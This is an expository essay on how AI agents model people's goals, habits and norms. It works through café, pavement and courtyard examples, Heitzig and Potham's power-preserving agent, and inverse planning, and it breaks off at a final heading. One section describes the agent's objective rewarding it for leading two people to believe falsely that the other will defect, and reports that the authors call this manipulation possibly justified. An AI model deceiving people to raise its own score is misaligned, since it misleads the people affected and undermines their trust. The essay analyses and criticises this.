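# Norms, habits and goals in an AI agent's model of what people want

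## What an AI agent's model of a person contains

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as booking a trip or clearing a table. Its world model is whatever it uses to predict what will happen next, including what would happen if it acted differently. The human model is the part of the world model that predicts how people act, given what they want, believe and are used to.

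Researchers build human models from a small stock of parts, and they take most of those parts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. They disagree about which parts carry the meaning: which of them tell the agent something about people, and which only describe the layout of the world. The disagreement is easier to follow with a small scene in view. A woman walks into a café. There is a queue at one till. A second counter is open, and nobody is standing at it. She joins the queue. (The scene is an invention, and so are all the numbers that go with it below.)

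### States, rewards and planners

A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the woman stands, how long the queue is, and whether the counter is open. An action is something she can do in that state. Here, she can either join the queue or walk to the counter. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how someone behaves but not why.

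The why enters with the reward function, a numerical statement of how much a person values each state or action. Since a sensible choice looks past the next moment, modellers usually work with an action value, written Q. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, define it as the reward for an action now plus the expected value of acting as well as possible from then on:

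Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, a′ is the best action available in that state, and E is the average over possible next states. For someone in a hurry, the Q of joining the queue is the total value of the dull wait and the coffee at the end.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for a function that turns a reward function into a policy, which determines behaviour. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. A perfect planner returns the policy that earns the most reward, while a human planner's policy reflects forgetfulness and reliance on routine. A planner and reward function are compatible with a person's behaviour if together they produce the policy she follows, and more than one pair can do this.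 For example, a woman queuing for coffee may enjoy waiting and plan well, or she may want her coffee quickly and be queuing out of routine.

A person's goal is what she is trying to achieve, and a reward function expresses it in numbers. The agent normally cannot see her goal, so many designs include a prior over goals, meaning the probabilities the agent gives to her possible goals before it has observed her. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) used a grid-shaped maze in which a person and a robot were after one of four coloured gems, and their prior gave each gem the same probability. An agent can also do without a prior. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe an agent they call goal-agnostic. It has only a goal-conditioned policy, which models how a person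 would act for each goal she might have, without specifying which goal she does have. They define a goal as a set of states in which it counts as attained.

### From goals to actions and back again

For the planner, the usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe as the standard model of human decision-making. It assumes that people choose better options exponentially more often:

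P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′, g))

The left side is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s. The sum on the right runs over every action a′ available to her, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. (Some authors, including Ying and colleagues, write a "temperature" T in place of 1/β.) With only two options, the formula depends only on the difference between their values. Horter and colleagues use this two-option form to model people comparing pairs of chatbot answers. Developers use such comparisons to train language models to give answers people prefer.

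Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, but Horter and colleagues object that a fixed β treats them all as uniform noise, while people err in patterns. They cite the Linda problem, in which subjects read a description of an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. No β of zero or more can reproduce this result, because the formula never gives the worse of two options more than half the probability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the formula on its own also doesn't describe learning, so an agent using it misreads someone who is still finding out which films she likes. They address this by modeling her as acting on her own estimate of the values, which approaches the true values over time.

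Modellers can also add other terms. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits such formulas to the choices of language models rather than people, adds a tendency to repeat or avoid earlier actions and a lapse rate, the probability that the chooser ignores the values and picks at random.

The Boltzmann formula runs from a goal to an action. An agent that watches someone act needs to run it backwards, and Bayes' rule does that:

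P(g | a) = P(a | g) × P(g) / Σ P(a | g′) × P(g′)

The probability of goal g after seeing action a is the prior for g times the probability of a under g, divided by the sum of that product over all candidate goals g′. The agent can update these probabilities after each action. Ying and colleagues give each goal a starting weight, which is its prior times the probability of any spoken instruction under that goal. After every action, they multiply the weight by the probability of that action under that goal. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives that goal's probability. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

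### Habits, norms and what others will do

People do many things without consulting their goals. A default policy is what a person does from habit or custom, before weighing the options for the goal at hand. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, mix it with the Boltzmann formula:

π(a | s, g) = ν × π⁰(a | s, g) + (1 − ν) × P(a | s, g)

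The person follows the default policy π⁰ with probability ν and otherwise chooses according to the Boltzmann model. The two modes have been compared to psychology's "system 1" (quick habit) and "system 2" (slower deliberation).

Their model also includes the person's expectations about others. The woman's action values depend on what she believes the other customers will do, and she may be wrong. If she expects glares on her way to the free counter, going there is worth less to her, even if nobody would look up. Such errors are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which all the landlords said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. An agent that inferred the landlords' expectations of others from their own willingness to let would be badly wrong.

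A norm is a shared expectation about what people in a given situation must, may or must not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists as norms both the rule against theft and the unwritten rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Habits need no such expectation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they think others do. On one influential account, by contrast, people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think people ought to follow it.

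A default policy, π⁰, is only a table of probabilities and doesn't record what a person believes. A woman who queues from habit can therefore have the same π⁰ on an ordinary day as a woman who queues because she thinks it is expected of her. If a sign goes up reading "order at either counter", the woman who was following a norm has a reason to switch, while the woman acting from habit will probably ignore the sign.

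### Three uses of "normative"

The word "normative" does three different jobs in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A human model can describe the norms people follow. "Customers here queue, and think that others should" is a factual claim about the customers, and an agent can rely on it without having a view on whether queueing is good. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, distinguish expectations about what people should do from statistical expectations about what they will do. A thorough human model would include both, along with the settings in which each applies. For example, hitting someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not in a café.

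The modeller also has to judge what counts as a mistake. A modeller who says the woman wants fast coffee and queues from habit is treating her queuing as a mistake by her own standards, while one who says she likes waiting is treating it as a success. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing behaviour alone cannot settle such a question. Settling it takes a further assumption about the person's rewards or mistakes, which they call a "normative assumption".

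The AI's own objective also contains value choices. The agent in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper tries to preserve people's power to attain their goals, and its formulas include what the paper calls normative parameters. One of these, ξ, sets how strongly the agent resists inequality of power between people. Suppose two people each have a single free choice between two options. At ξ = 1, no gain for one person can make up for taking away the other's choice. Facts about how people behave can't show that ξ = 1 is correct, and knowing ξ doesn't help predict what the woman will do.

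The normative content of the human model therefore covers the description of norms and the judgement of mistakes, but not parameters like ξ. The boundary is not exact, because a modeller can express a value choice about the AI as a human belief. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham have the modelled person assume that the AI will take the least helpful action it has not ruled out. They say they chose this assumption because it gives the AI an incentive to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

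### Structure and meaning

A related distinction is between structural information, about which actions can lead to which states and with what probability, and semantic information, about what those states and actions mean to people. Heitzig and Potham want their agent to rely mainly on structural information because they think a robot can infer it robustly from its world model.

One way to tell the two apart is to remove all the labels, replacing every state in the café with a number and every action with a letter. The agent can still work out that action *b* leads to the state with the coffee in fewer steps than action *a*, but it no longer knows that the people standing in a row are a queue, or that walking past them may look like pushing in. It is less clear whether goals survive the relabelling. "Be in state 17" does, but "have a pleasant quarter of an hour" survives only if somebody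 has already worked out which numbered states are pleasant.

### The café queue, step by step

Suppose β is 1 and the agent considers two hypotheses about the woman. Under A, she wants coffee fast, so the counter is worth 10 to her and the queue is worth 5. Under B, she likes waiting, so the counter is worth 5 and the queue is worth 10. Few people like waiting, so the agent's prior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of A.

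Take first a human model with no habits or norms in it. She joins the queue, and the Boltzmann formula gives the probability of that under each hypothesis:

P(queue | A) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.0067

P(queue | B) = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁵) ≈ 0.9933

Bayes' rule combines these with the prior:

P(B | queue) = (0.01 × 0.9933) / (0.01 × 0.9933 + 0.99 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.60

A single observation takes the agent from 99% sure that she is in a hurry to about 60% sure that she likes waiting. An assistant acting on that belief might well leave her waiting.

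Now give the agent a default policy. With probability 0.8 the woman acts on a habit, whichever hypothesis is true, and the habit picks the queue 95% of the time. With the remaining probability of 0.2 she chooses as before:

P(queue | A) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.7613

P(queue | B) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9933 ≈ 0.9587

P(B | queue) = (0.01 × 0.9587) / (0.01 × 0.9587 + 0.99 × 0.7613) ≈ 0.013

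The probability of B falls to about 1.3%, barely above the 1% it started from. Joining the queue was 148 times as likely under B as under A in the model without habits, but it is only 1.26 times as likely once the habit is included. If each visit counted as independent evidence, the agent would have to see her queue 20 times before B overtook A. The agent would have learned more if she had broken the habit and walked to the counter, because that is 5.8 times as likely under A as under B.

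It is tempting to conclude that the agent was saved by knowing about queues. Changing one assumption at a time makes this less obvious.

| Human model | Chance she queues if A | Chance she queues if B | Probability of B after she queues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No habit, β = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 60% |
| Habit with weight 0.8, picks the queue 95% of the time | 76.1% | 95.9% | 1.3% |
| Same weight, but a coin toss in place of the habit | 40.1% | 59.9% | 1.5% |
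| Same weight, but the habit picks the counter 95% of the time | 4.1% | 23.9% | 5.5% |
| No habit, β = 0.1 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 1.6% |
| Queue habit as above, but even odds between A and B at the start | 76.1% | 95.9% | 56% |

B still drops to 1.5% if a coin toss replaces the queueing habit. So most of the fall came from the weight of 0.8, which assumes that she usually doesn't choose by her goal, and little came from the custom of queueing itself. The custom matters far more for predicting her behaviour, since a hurried customer queues 76% of the time with the habit and 40% with the coin toss. Cutting β to 0.1 in a model with no habit has almost the same effect on B, because it treats her as someone who often makes mistakes. With even starting odds, the habit leaves B slightly ahead.

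These numbers are illustrative, and different ones would change how much each part of the model contributes to the result. People who build human models would also disagree about which part matters most. Heitzig and Potham would point to the habit and its weight, since they hold that habits, norms and expectations about others are the only parts of the world model with much semantic load. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour would point to the two reward functions and the 99-to-1 prior, because without them there is nothing to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann would say the decisive step came earlier, when the modeller allowed that queueing might be a lapse. Others would have the agent start with the queue itself, as a practice the customers share, before considering what any one of them wants.

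## First view: habits, norms and expectations about others carry the meaning

Heitzig and Potham propose an agent that holds a list of goals the woman in the café might have, estimates how likely she would be to attain each one if she set out to, and acts to keep many of them within her reach. It never tries to work out which goal she has, or whether she is in a hurry. They prefer this design because people's goals change, behaviour fits more than one goal, and any prediction of someone's goal stays uncertain. They published it in August 2025 and rebuilt it in a new paper in August 2026, where they adopt the working hypothesis that such an agent can be both useful and safe without any belief about what anyone actually wants.

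The agent still has to predict what people will do, and that is where Heitzig and Potham put most of its understanding of them.

### The human model, term by term

In the 2025 paper, the goal-conditioned policy starts from the value the woman attaches to each action:

Q(s, a, g) = E_μ [ min_r E [ U(s′, g) + γ × V(s′, g) ] ]

U is 1 if the next state s′ attains goal g, and 0 otherwise. V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is a discount factor just below 1, which makes a goal count for less the longer it takes. μ stands for her expectations about what other people will do, and E_μ averages over them. The term min_r means she assumes the agent will take whichever action would hurt her most, among those it has not ruled out.

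These values are used in the Boltzmann part of the mixture of habit and choice. The habit weight ν, the default policy π⁰, the rationality β and the expectations μ can all vary with the situation and the goal. For example, a person may go through a ticket barrier out of habit but think hard about which flat to rent.

The agent judges how well she will actually fare by using its own predictions of the other customers rather than her expectations. It doesn't know their goals either, so it works out what each of them would do under every goal on their lists and averages the results, giving each goal equal weight. If she queues because she fears glares that the agent doesn't expect, it predicts that she will stay but that she would have lost nothing by leaving.

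Heitzig and Potham write that ν, μ and π⁰ are "the only significantly 'semantically loaded' elements of the world model" because they reflect social norms. On this account, β is just a number and a goal is just a set of states, so an agent could handle both without any labels. But an agent has to understand people to know that those in a given place queue and expect others to. They add that systems built on language models already understand such norms.

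The 2026 paper gives the claim less prominence. Its theory now accepts any goal-conditioned human policy, wherever it comes from. The mixture of habit and choice is now in an appendix as one example of a human model, along with the sentence about semantic load. The worst-case term has been removed. In the proofs about the agent's conduct, people mostly follow the Boltzmann formula or make mistakes at a fixed rate, and have no habits or norms. Heitzig and Potham now "hypothesize without formal analysis" that the agent will follow norms.

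### From chances to bits of power

The 2026 paper defines the woman's capability C for a goal g by a recursion:

C(s, g) = 1 if the state s attains g

C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(s′, g) ] otherwise

If everything ends before she attains g, C is 0. So C is the discounted chance that she attains g, assuming she pursues it, other people act as the agent predicts, and the agent follows its own policy.

Heitzig and Potham combine a person's capabilities for all her goals into one number, her power, by deriving a formula from conditions it must meet. Renaming the goals must not change the number, and the effect of changing one capability must not depend on the others. The number must therefore have the form F(Σ f(C)), where C is her capability for a goal and the sum has one term per goal. Adding a goal she can't reach must change nothing, so f(0) = 0. Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable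 goal to a more attainable one must raise her power, so f must curve upwards. Delaying every goal by the same factor must not change which of two situations is better, which leaves only f(C) = C^ζ, with ζ above 1.

The last condition concerns two unrelated situations side by side, where her power should be the sum of her power in each. A goal in the combined situation is a pair of goals, and the chance of attaining both is the product of the two chances. The sum over all pairs is therefore the product of the two separate sums, and the function that turns products into sums is the logarithm. The result, in bits, is

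I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on her list. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits. At ζ = 2, someone with a half chance at each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, less than the one bit of someone with two certain options.

They justify setting ζ to 2 by symmetry. If chance alone picks one of k outcomes, each with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ k. At ζ = 2 this is −log₂ k, the negative of the value for full control. The argument is tidy but hardly compelling, which matters because ζ has a large effect on what the agent does.

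The agent combines everyone's power, now and later, into a single long-term score and favours actions that raise it. It favours them only "softly", sometimes taking a lower-scoring action, because the score may leave out something important about power.

### Keeping to the right

A delivery robot and a woman approach each other on a narrow pavement. She is going to either the bakery or the pharmacy. Both shops are behind the robot and about to close, so if she and the robot collide, she will be too late. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left.

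Suppose the local custom is to keep right and she follows it from habit with probability 0.9. Otherwise she thinks about it, but because she expects the worst of the robot, both sides look equally bad and she picks one at random. So she keeps right with probability 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, whichever shop she wants. If the robot also keeps right, then ignoring the discount, C is 0.95 for both goals, and with ζ = 2 her power is log₂(2 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.85 bits. If the custom is missing from the human model, she is equally likely to take either side, C is 0.5, and her power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit.

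| Her behaviour in the human model | Her power if the robot keeps right | Her power if the robot keeps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Custom of keeping right | 0.85 bits | −7.6 bits |
| No custom | −1 bit | −1 bit |
| Custom of keeping left | −7.6 bits | 0.85 bits |

A robot that knows the custom keeps right, and would keep left if the custom were reversed. It has no rule about pavements and no opinion on which side is proper, and it never works out which shop she wants. The two goals affect both columns equally, so they don't change the comparison. The claim about semantic load looks strongest in cases like this.

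The corresponding example in the 2025 paper is about cars. On a busy road, the expectations μ are enough to favour keeping right. Each driver expects the others to keep right, so keeping right is worth more to her whatever her destination, and the agent does the same to avoid collisions. When the agent meets a single driver, there are no other people for μ to describe, so only a habit in π⁰ can favour one side.

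The robot can also commit to a side, for example by signalling which one it will take. With no custom and β = 5, the woman on the pavement then chooses the matching side 99.3% of the time, which gives her 0.98 bits, more than the custom gave her. An agent that can make itself predictable therefore has less need to know the local norm. But if she habitually keeps right and the robot commits to the left, she gets −5.7 bits, because nine times in ten she won't act on the signal.

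Heitzig and Potham predict that the agent will follow norms that generally help people attain their goals. The formulas give no weight to a norm as such, so if a custom makes people's goals harder to attain, the agent's only reason to follow it is the trouble that breaking it would cause.

Habits can also lower a person's calculated power. If "get coffee quickly" and "spend a while in the queue" are the two goals in the café example, with the same probabilities as before, the queueing habit gives her a 0.24 probability of attaining the first and 0.96 of attaining the second, for a power of −0.03 bits. Without the habit, she could attain either with probability 0.99, for a power of 0.98 bits. The agent can therefore gain about one bit by calling her over to the free counter or otherwise breaking the habit. Whether she would thank it depends on whether she regards her queueing as a lapse, but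 the formula counts a habit as a failure whenever it gets in the way of the goal being considered, whatever she thinks of it.

### How long a menu should be

One of the clearest results in both papers concerns how many options to offer. Suppose the agent can put k options in front of someone, each attaining a different goal, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with the option she wants worth 1 and all the others worth 0. Her chance of picking the right one is

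C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and her power is log₂(k × C^ζ). A longer menu covers more goals but makes each one harder to hit. Power peaks where the two effects balance:

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

The 2025 paper suggests values of β between 3 and 7 for people who err between 5% and 0.1% of the time. With ζ = 2, β = 3 gives a menu of 19 options and β = 7 gives one of nearly 1,100. An agent that maximised the number of distinguishable outcomes without modelling mistakes would add options without limit.

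The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because at ζ = 2 people get what they want from the best menu only slightly more than half the time (53% with β = 3 and 19 options). Setting ζ to 5 would shorten the menu to five options and raise the chance to 83%.

How often the agent checks an order before carrying it out also depends on its assumptions about human mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 example, a person wants one of two things done, errs 10% of the time at each step, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent obeys at once, her capability is 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958, so the agent asks once. The 2025 version of the calculation didn't discount the first round of questions, and the agent asked twice.

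In these examples the results depend on β, the error rate, ζ and the discount, and not on ν, μ or π⁰. β measures how often someone chooses the better option, and which option is better depends on her goal, so estimating β from her choices requires knowing or assuming what she wanted. This counts against a reply Heitzig and Potham could make, that β is influential without being meaningful, like the speed of light. They cite work that estimates mental workload from brain signals as a possible way to estimate β, but someone would first have to match workload to mistakes, which requires deciding what counts as a mistake.

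### The key and the door

The 2025 paper also reports an experiment in a small grid of cells. A simulated human wants to reach a green square behind a locked door but can't open it. The robot can fetch the key but has no information about the green square. It treats every open cell as a goal the human might have.

Training had two phases. The program first learned how the human would behave for each possible goal, and the robot then learned which of its own actions led to more human power. The method was tabular, meaning it stored a separate value for each combination of state and action and used no neural network. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random seeds. In all five runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. The last step is the most significant because nobody had rewarded the robot for making room. It moved because standing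 in the doorway put the cells behind it out of the human's reach, which was enough to lower its score.

The experiment shows that the objective can produce sensible help in a world small enough to tabulate. It provides much less evidence about habits and norms. There was only one human, so μ had nobody to describe, and the default policy made every move equally likely. The robot's success came from the map and the list of goals. The three terms that Heitzig and Potham single out therefore carried no information about people in their only experiment.

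### How finely the goals are divided

An agent can open one of two locked doors. The first leads to a library, where the agent lists three goals people might have: borrow a book, read the newspaper, or use a computer. The second leads to a clinic, where it lists only one, seeing a doctor. If people can attain every goal behind an open door with certainty, opening the library gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and opening the clinic gives them log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so the agent opens the library.

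If the designer replaces "see a doctor" with four kinds of appointment, the clinic becomes worth 2 bits and the agent opens that instead. Only the list of goals has changed. The buildings are the same, and so are the people, with all their habits, norms and expectations. The conditions behind the formula prevent it from taking into account what a goal is about, so it relies on the number of entries where ordinary judgement would consider importance.

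The list also affects predictions, because the agent gives each goal on it equal weight when averaging over what other people might want. If the list for a café customer is "order coffee", "order tea", "order cake" and "leave", the agent predicts that three in four strangers will head for the till. If the list's author merges the three orders into one goal, the prediction drops to one in two. The agent therefore uses a prior over goals, set by whoever wrote the list, even though it forms no belief about anyone's actual goal.

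This does not undermine every result. In an example from the 2025 paper, the agent divides money between two people, each of whom can pay to have certain features of the world set as they like. Heitzig and Potham show that an equal split remains best whether they give demanding goals less weight or exponentially more. But both people have the same list of features, so any change to the weights affects them equally. The library and the clinic offer different goals, so the weights decide the outcome in that case.

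Heitzig and Potham concede the point in an appendix to the 2026 paper. A separate list of goals, they write, invites "distortions through misspecification and manipulation", for example because some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader. Their remedy is to do without a separate list and treat every possible state of the world as a goal. Power then follows from a recursion over states:

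2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ P(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

P(s′) is the probability that she gets to the next state s′ if she tries to. The 1 stands for the state she is already in. This also takes less computation, since the agent no longer has to go through the goals one by one.

With this remedy, the difficulty becomes that the result depends on how the world model divides the world into states. Suppose γ is 1 and she can enter a room, after which nothing more happens. If the world model represents being in the room as a single state, the recursion gives 1 + 1 = 2, or 1 bit. If the model records which of seven chairs she sits on, the recursion gives 1 + 7 = 8, or 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham rejected a similar idea in 2025, writing that goals consisting of single final states were too specific for complex environments and would not behave well when somebody refined the world model. In 2026 they list the world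 model's level of detail among the things that outsiders should try to break.

A further result shows how much depends on having a good list of goals. Several research groups have designed assistants around "empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions can influence future states, without reference to goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case with four goals, seven switches that matter to none of them, and three time steps. A robot can either free the switches and block every goal, or freeze the switches and let the person reach whichever goal she likes. Empowerment is higher when the robot frees the useless switches (9 bits) than when it helps her reach a goal (about 3.7 bits). With the four goals listed, individual power is higher when the robot helps.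 It is then 2 bits, whereas freeing the switches leaves her with a capability of zero for every goal.

If every state counts as a goal, the switches become valuable again. With γ = 1, and with the episode ending once she reaches one of the four goals, the recursion gives about 9.2 bits for the switches and 4 bits for the help. Heitzig and Potham could accept this on principle, since a person might conceivably want the switches in any given position. But an agent that acted on this would be of little use to anyone who wanted one of the four goals. To conclude that the switches don't matter, the agent has to judge which goals people plausibly have.

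Heitzig and Potham hinted at a source for that judgement in the 2025 paper, where they hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. The agent would then need no data about particular individuals, but the goals would bring a good deal of meaning into the system. They also mention a middle course, in which the agent weights the goals by a prior and updates it from what it observes. In later work, Heitzig, Ruiz-Serra and Gavenčiak are blunter about the weakness. They write that the power measure "inherits the choice of its goal family" and that a robot maximising it can exploit that choice. They leave the repair to another manuscript.

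So the claim that habits, norms and expectations carry the meaning holds only if the goals and states are already fixed. Once someone has drawn up a sensible list of goals and a sensible description of the world's states, habits and expectations are most of what the agent still has to understand about people, but drawing those up also takes understanding.

### Expectations the agent could falsify

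If expectations about others affect what people can attain, an agent that can influence those expectations has a motive to do so. The 2025 paper gives an example in which two people, each with a single goal, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6.

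Each person does best by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate, and by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, since cooperating then succeeds with probability 1/3 and defecting with only 1/6. When their expectations are accurate, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the agent can lead each to believe, wrongly, that the other will defect, both cooperate, and both succeed with probability 3/4.

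The agent's score favours the deception. The 2026 formula for combining people's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, accurate expectations give −3.3 bits and the false ones give −1.8 bits. Heitzig and Potham point out that the total chance of success is higher as well, and say this might justify the manipulation. They leave open whether such effects are undesirable, given that they occur only when they increase aggregate power. For designers who want to prevent them, they suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about each other and what the agent predicts. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to share its predictions. Neither paper tests it.

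This is good evidence that μ matters, and it makes the design awkward. The agent is supposed to learn from μ how people understand one another, but the score also rewards it for changing μ whenever a false belief works better than a true one.

The model handles people's beliefs about the agent itself differently. The 2025 version assumes that people expect the worst of the agent's possible actions. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption "not for realism" but to encourage commitments, since every action the agent rules out makes the worst case less bad. Real people often expect a delivery robot to get out of their way, and a model that assumes otherwise will mispredict them. The assumption also isn't always needed to encourage commitment. In Heitzig and Potham's example of a robot with two unlabelled buttons, the person presses one at random whether they expect the worst case or an average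 over the robot's possible actions, so the robot does better to commit either way. The 2026 version assumes only that people give some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out. This is more believable, though the appendix still describes the example model as focusing on giving the robot the right incentives.

### Who is counted, and by whose model

The sum in the formula for P runs over people, so the agent has to know who they are. Without labels, nothing marks the woman in the café as a person and the coffee machine as equipment. If the world model leaves somebody out, the agent can take away that person's last choice without lowering its score. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over who counts as human to arise in very large settings. But the set of people is part of the world model from the start, and carries at least as much meaning as a habit of queueing, so the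 question arises in even the smallest setting.

The parameter ξ is part of the agent's objective, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about the world model, but it does change what the agent does. Suppose two people could have 2 bits of power each, or one could have 1 bit and the other 4. The agent prefers the equal division at ξ = 1, although the total is lower, and the unequal one at ξ = 0.1. Protection for people with little power grows steeply with ξ. At ξ = 3, no gain to seven other people with one bit each can make up for one person's loss of their only bit. Two further parameters set the agent's aversion to uneven power over time and to uncertainty.

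Heitzig and Potham's main worry is that training might produce human models that are "convenient" but inaccurate, leading to "wishful thinking". In 2025 they named ν, π⁰, β and μ as the likely places for it, and in 2026 they added the choice of goals. In the pavement example, a small error would be enough. A robot that wrongly believes the woman keeps to the right by custom assigns her 0.85 bits of power, while a robot that correctly regards her as unpredictable assigns her −1. The mistaken robot scores 1.85 bits more for the same behaviour, though she is just as likely to miss the shop. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise say that the results they prove about this measure of power apply to the actual person only as far as the agent's model of her is accurate.

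## Second view: goals carry the meaning and can be inferred from behaviour

Many researchers in robotics and cognitive science think that an agent can and should form a view on what the woman in the café wants, which Heitzig and Potham's agent does not do. They model a person as pursuing a goal by roughly sensible means, and they infer the goal from what the person does.

The best argument for this view is that knowing people's goals helps predict what they will do when circumstances change. If the café moves its till across the room, a record of where people used to queue helps little, but an agent that knows a customer wants coffee quickly can work out where she will go. (Heitzig and Potham's human model can replan too, but only for each possible goal separately.) Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* that even babies seem to reason this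 way. In experiments they cite, infants between six and twelve months old expected someone with a goal to take the most efficient route to it, even after the obstacles changed.

### Running a plan backwards

Baker and colleagues call their method inverse planning. Suppose a woman is crossing a courtyard to reach either the library or the post office, and she walks round a wall instead of going through a gap in it. The library is 10 steps away if she walks round and 12 if she goes through the gap. The post office is 12 steps away if she walks round and 10 if she goes through the gap.

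To infer where she is going, an agent first proposes explanations, each made up of a goal and a belief. She may want the library or the post office, and she may or may not know about the gap, so the agent gives each of the four explanations a probability of 25%. It then simulates the plan that each would produce. With a utility loss of 1 per step and β = 0.5, a woman who knows about the gap walks round with probability e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73 if she wants the library and 0.27 if she wants the post office. A woman who doesn't know about the gap always walks round. Finally, the agent compares these plans with what she did and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

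| Goal | Does she know about the gap? | Chance she walks round | Probability after she does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library | Yes | 73% | 24.4% |
| Post office | Yes | 27% | 9.0% |
| Library | No | 100% | 33.3% |
| Post office | No | 100% | 33.3% |

The agent now puts the probability that she is heading for the library at 58%, up from 50%. The probability that she is unaware of the gap has also risen, to 67%. An agent that assumed she knew the courtyard would have put the library at 73%. To predict her next move, the agent works out what she would do under each explanation and averages the results, weighted by each explanation's probability.

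The models in the 2009 paper leave out beliefs and assume that the walker knows the layout. To test them, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animated dots moving through mazes with three marked destinations, and asked at various points how likely each destination was. A model in which the dot occasionally changed its goal correlated 0.97 with their answers, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal, because the fixed-goal model could treat a change of direction only as noise. People also took account of routes the dot could have used. When a dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, they rated the destination that the gap led to as less likely.

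A much simpler rule, which takes the dot's goal to be whatever it last moved towards, did nearly as well, at 0.96. It failed when the last few steps fitted two destinations equally, because people then relied on the earlier part of the route, as the planning models did. The rule did worse in another experiment, where 23 people watched a dot's past journeys and predicted its route from a new starting point. A planning model that allowed for a stop along the way correlated 0.96 with their predictions, while an extended version of the simple rule correlated only 0.54.

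This is good evidence that people attribute goals by something like inverse planning, but not that the goals they attribute are correct. The experimenters scripted the dots and told participants that each was an alien heading for a goal. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy directly in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. They showed people four to eight moves by a computer-controlled player and asked which of two goals it was pursuing. When the program wasn't designed to make its goal clear, people were right 55% to 60% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

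### Learning how much each thing matters

A list of destinations suits a maze, but people often want several things to different degrees. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, handles this by describing each path with a set of features, such as minutes spent waiting or streets crossed. Each feature has a weight, and the reward of a path is the weighted sum of its features:

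P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Σ exp(w · f(path′))

Here f(path) is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, and the sum runs over every path the person could have taken. The formula applies the Boltzmann idea to whole paths instead of single actions. "Maximum entropy" means the probabilities are as even as possible while matching the person's average feature values.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes how much of each feature the resulting paths would contain on average, and compares that with what the person did. It raises the weight of any feature the person shows more of than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the two match.

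For example, a man can walk home through a park or along a main road, and he takes the park on three days out of four. With a single feature, "goes through the park", the predicted share of park days is exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1). At w = 0 this is a half, which is too low, so the algorithm raises w until the share reaches three quarters, at w = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If the map instead shows two separate paths through the park, the predicted share becomes 2 exp(w) / (2 exp(w) + 1), and the weight that gives three quarters falls to about 0.41. The man's behaviour is the same, but he seems to like the park much less, because the formula starts by treating every path on the map as equally likely.

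### An assistant that learns while it helps

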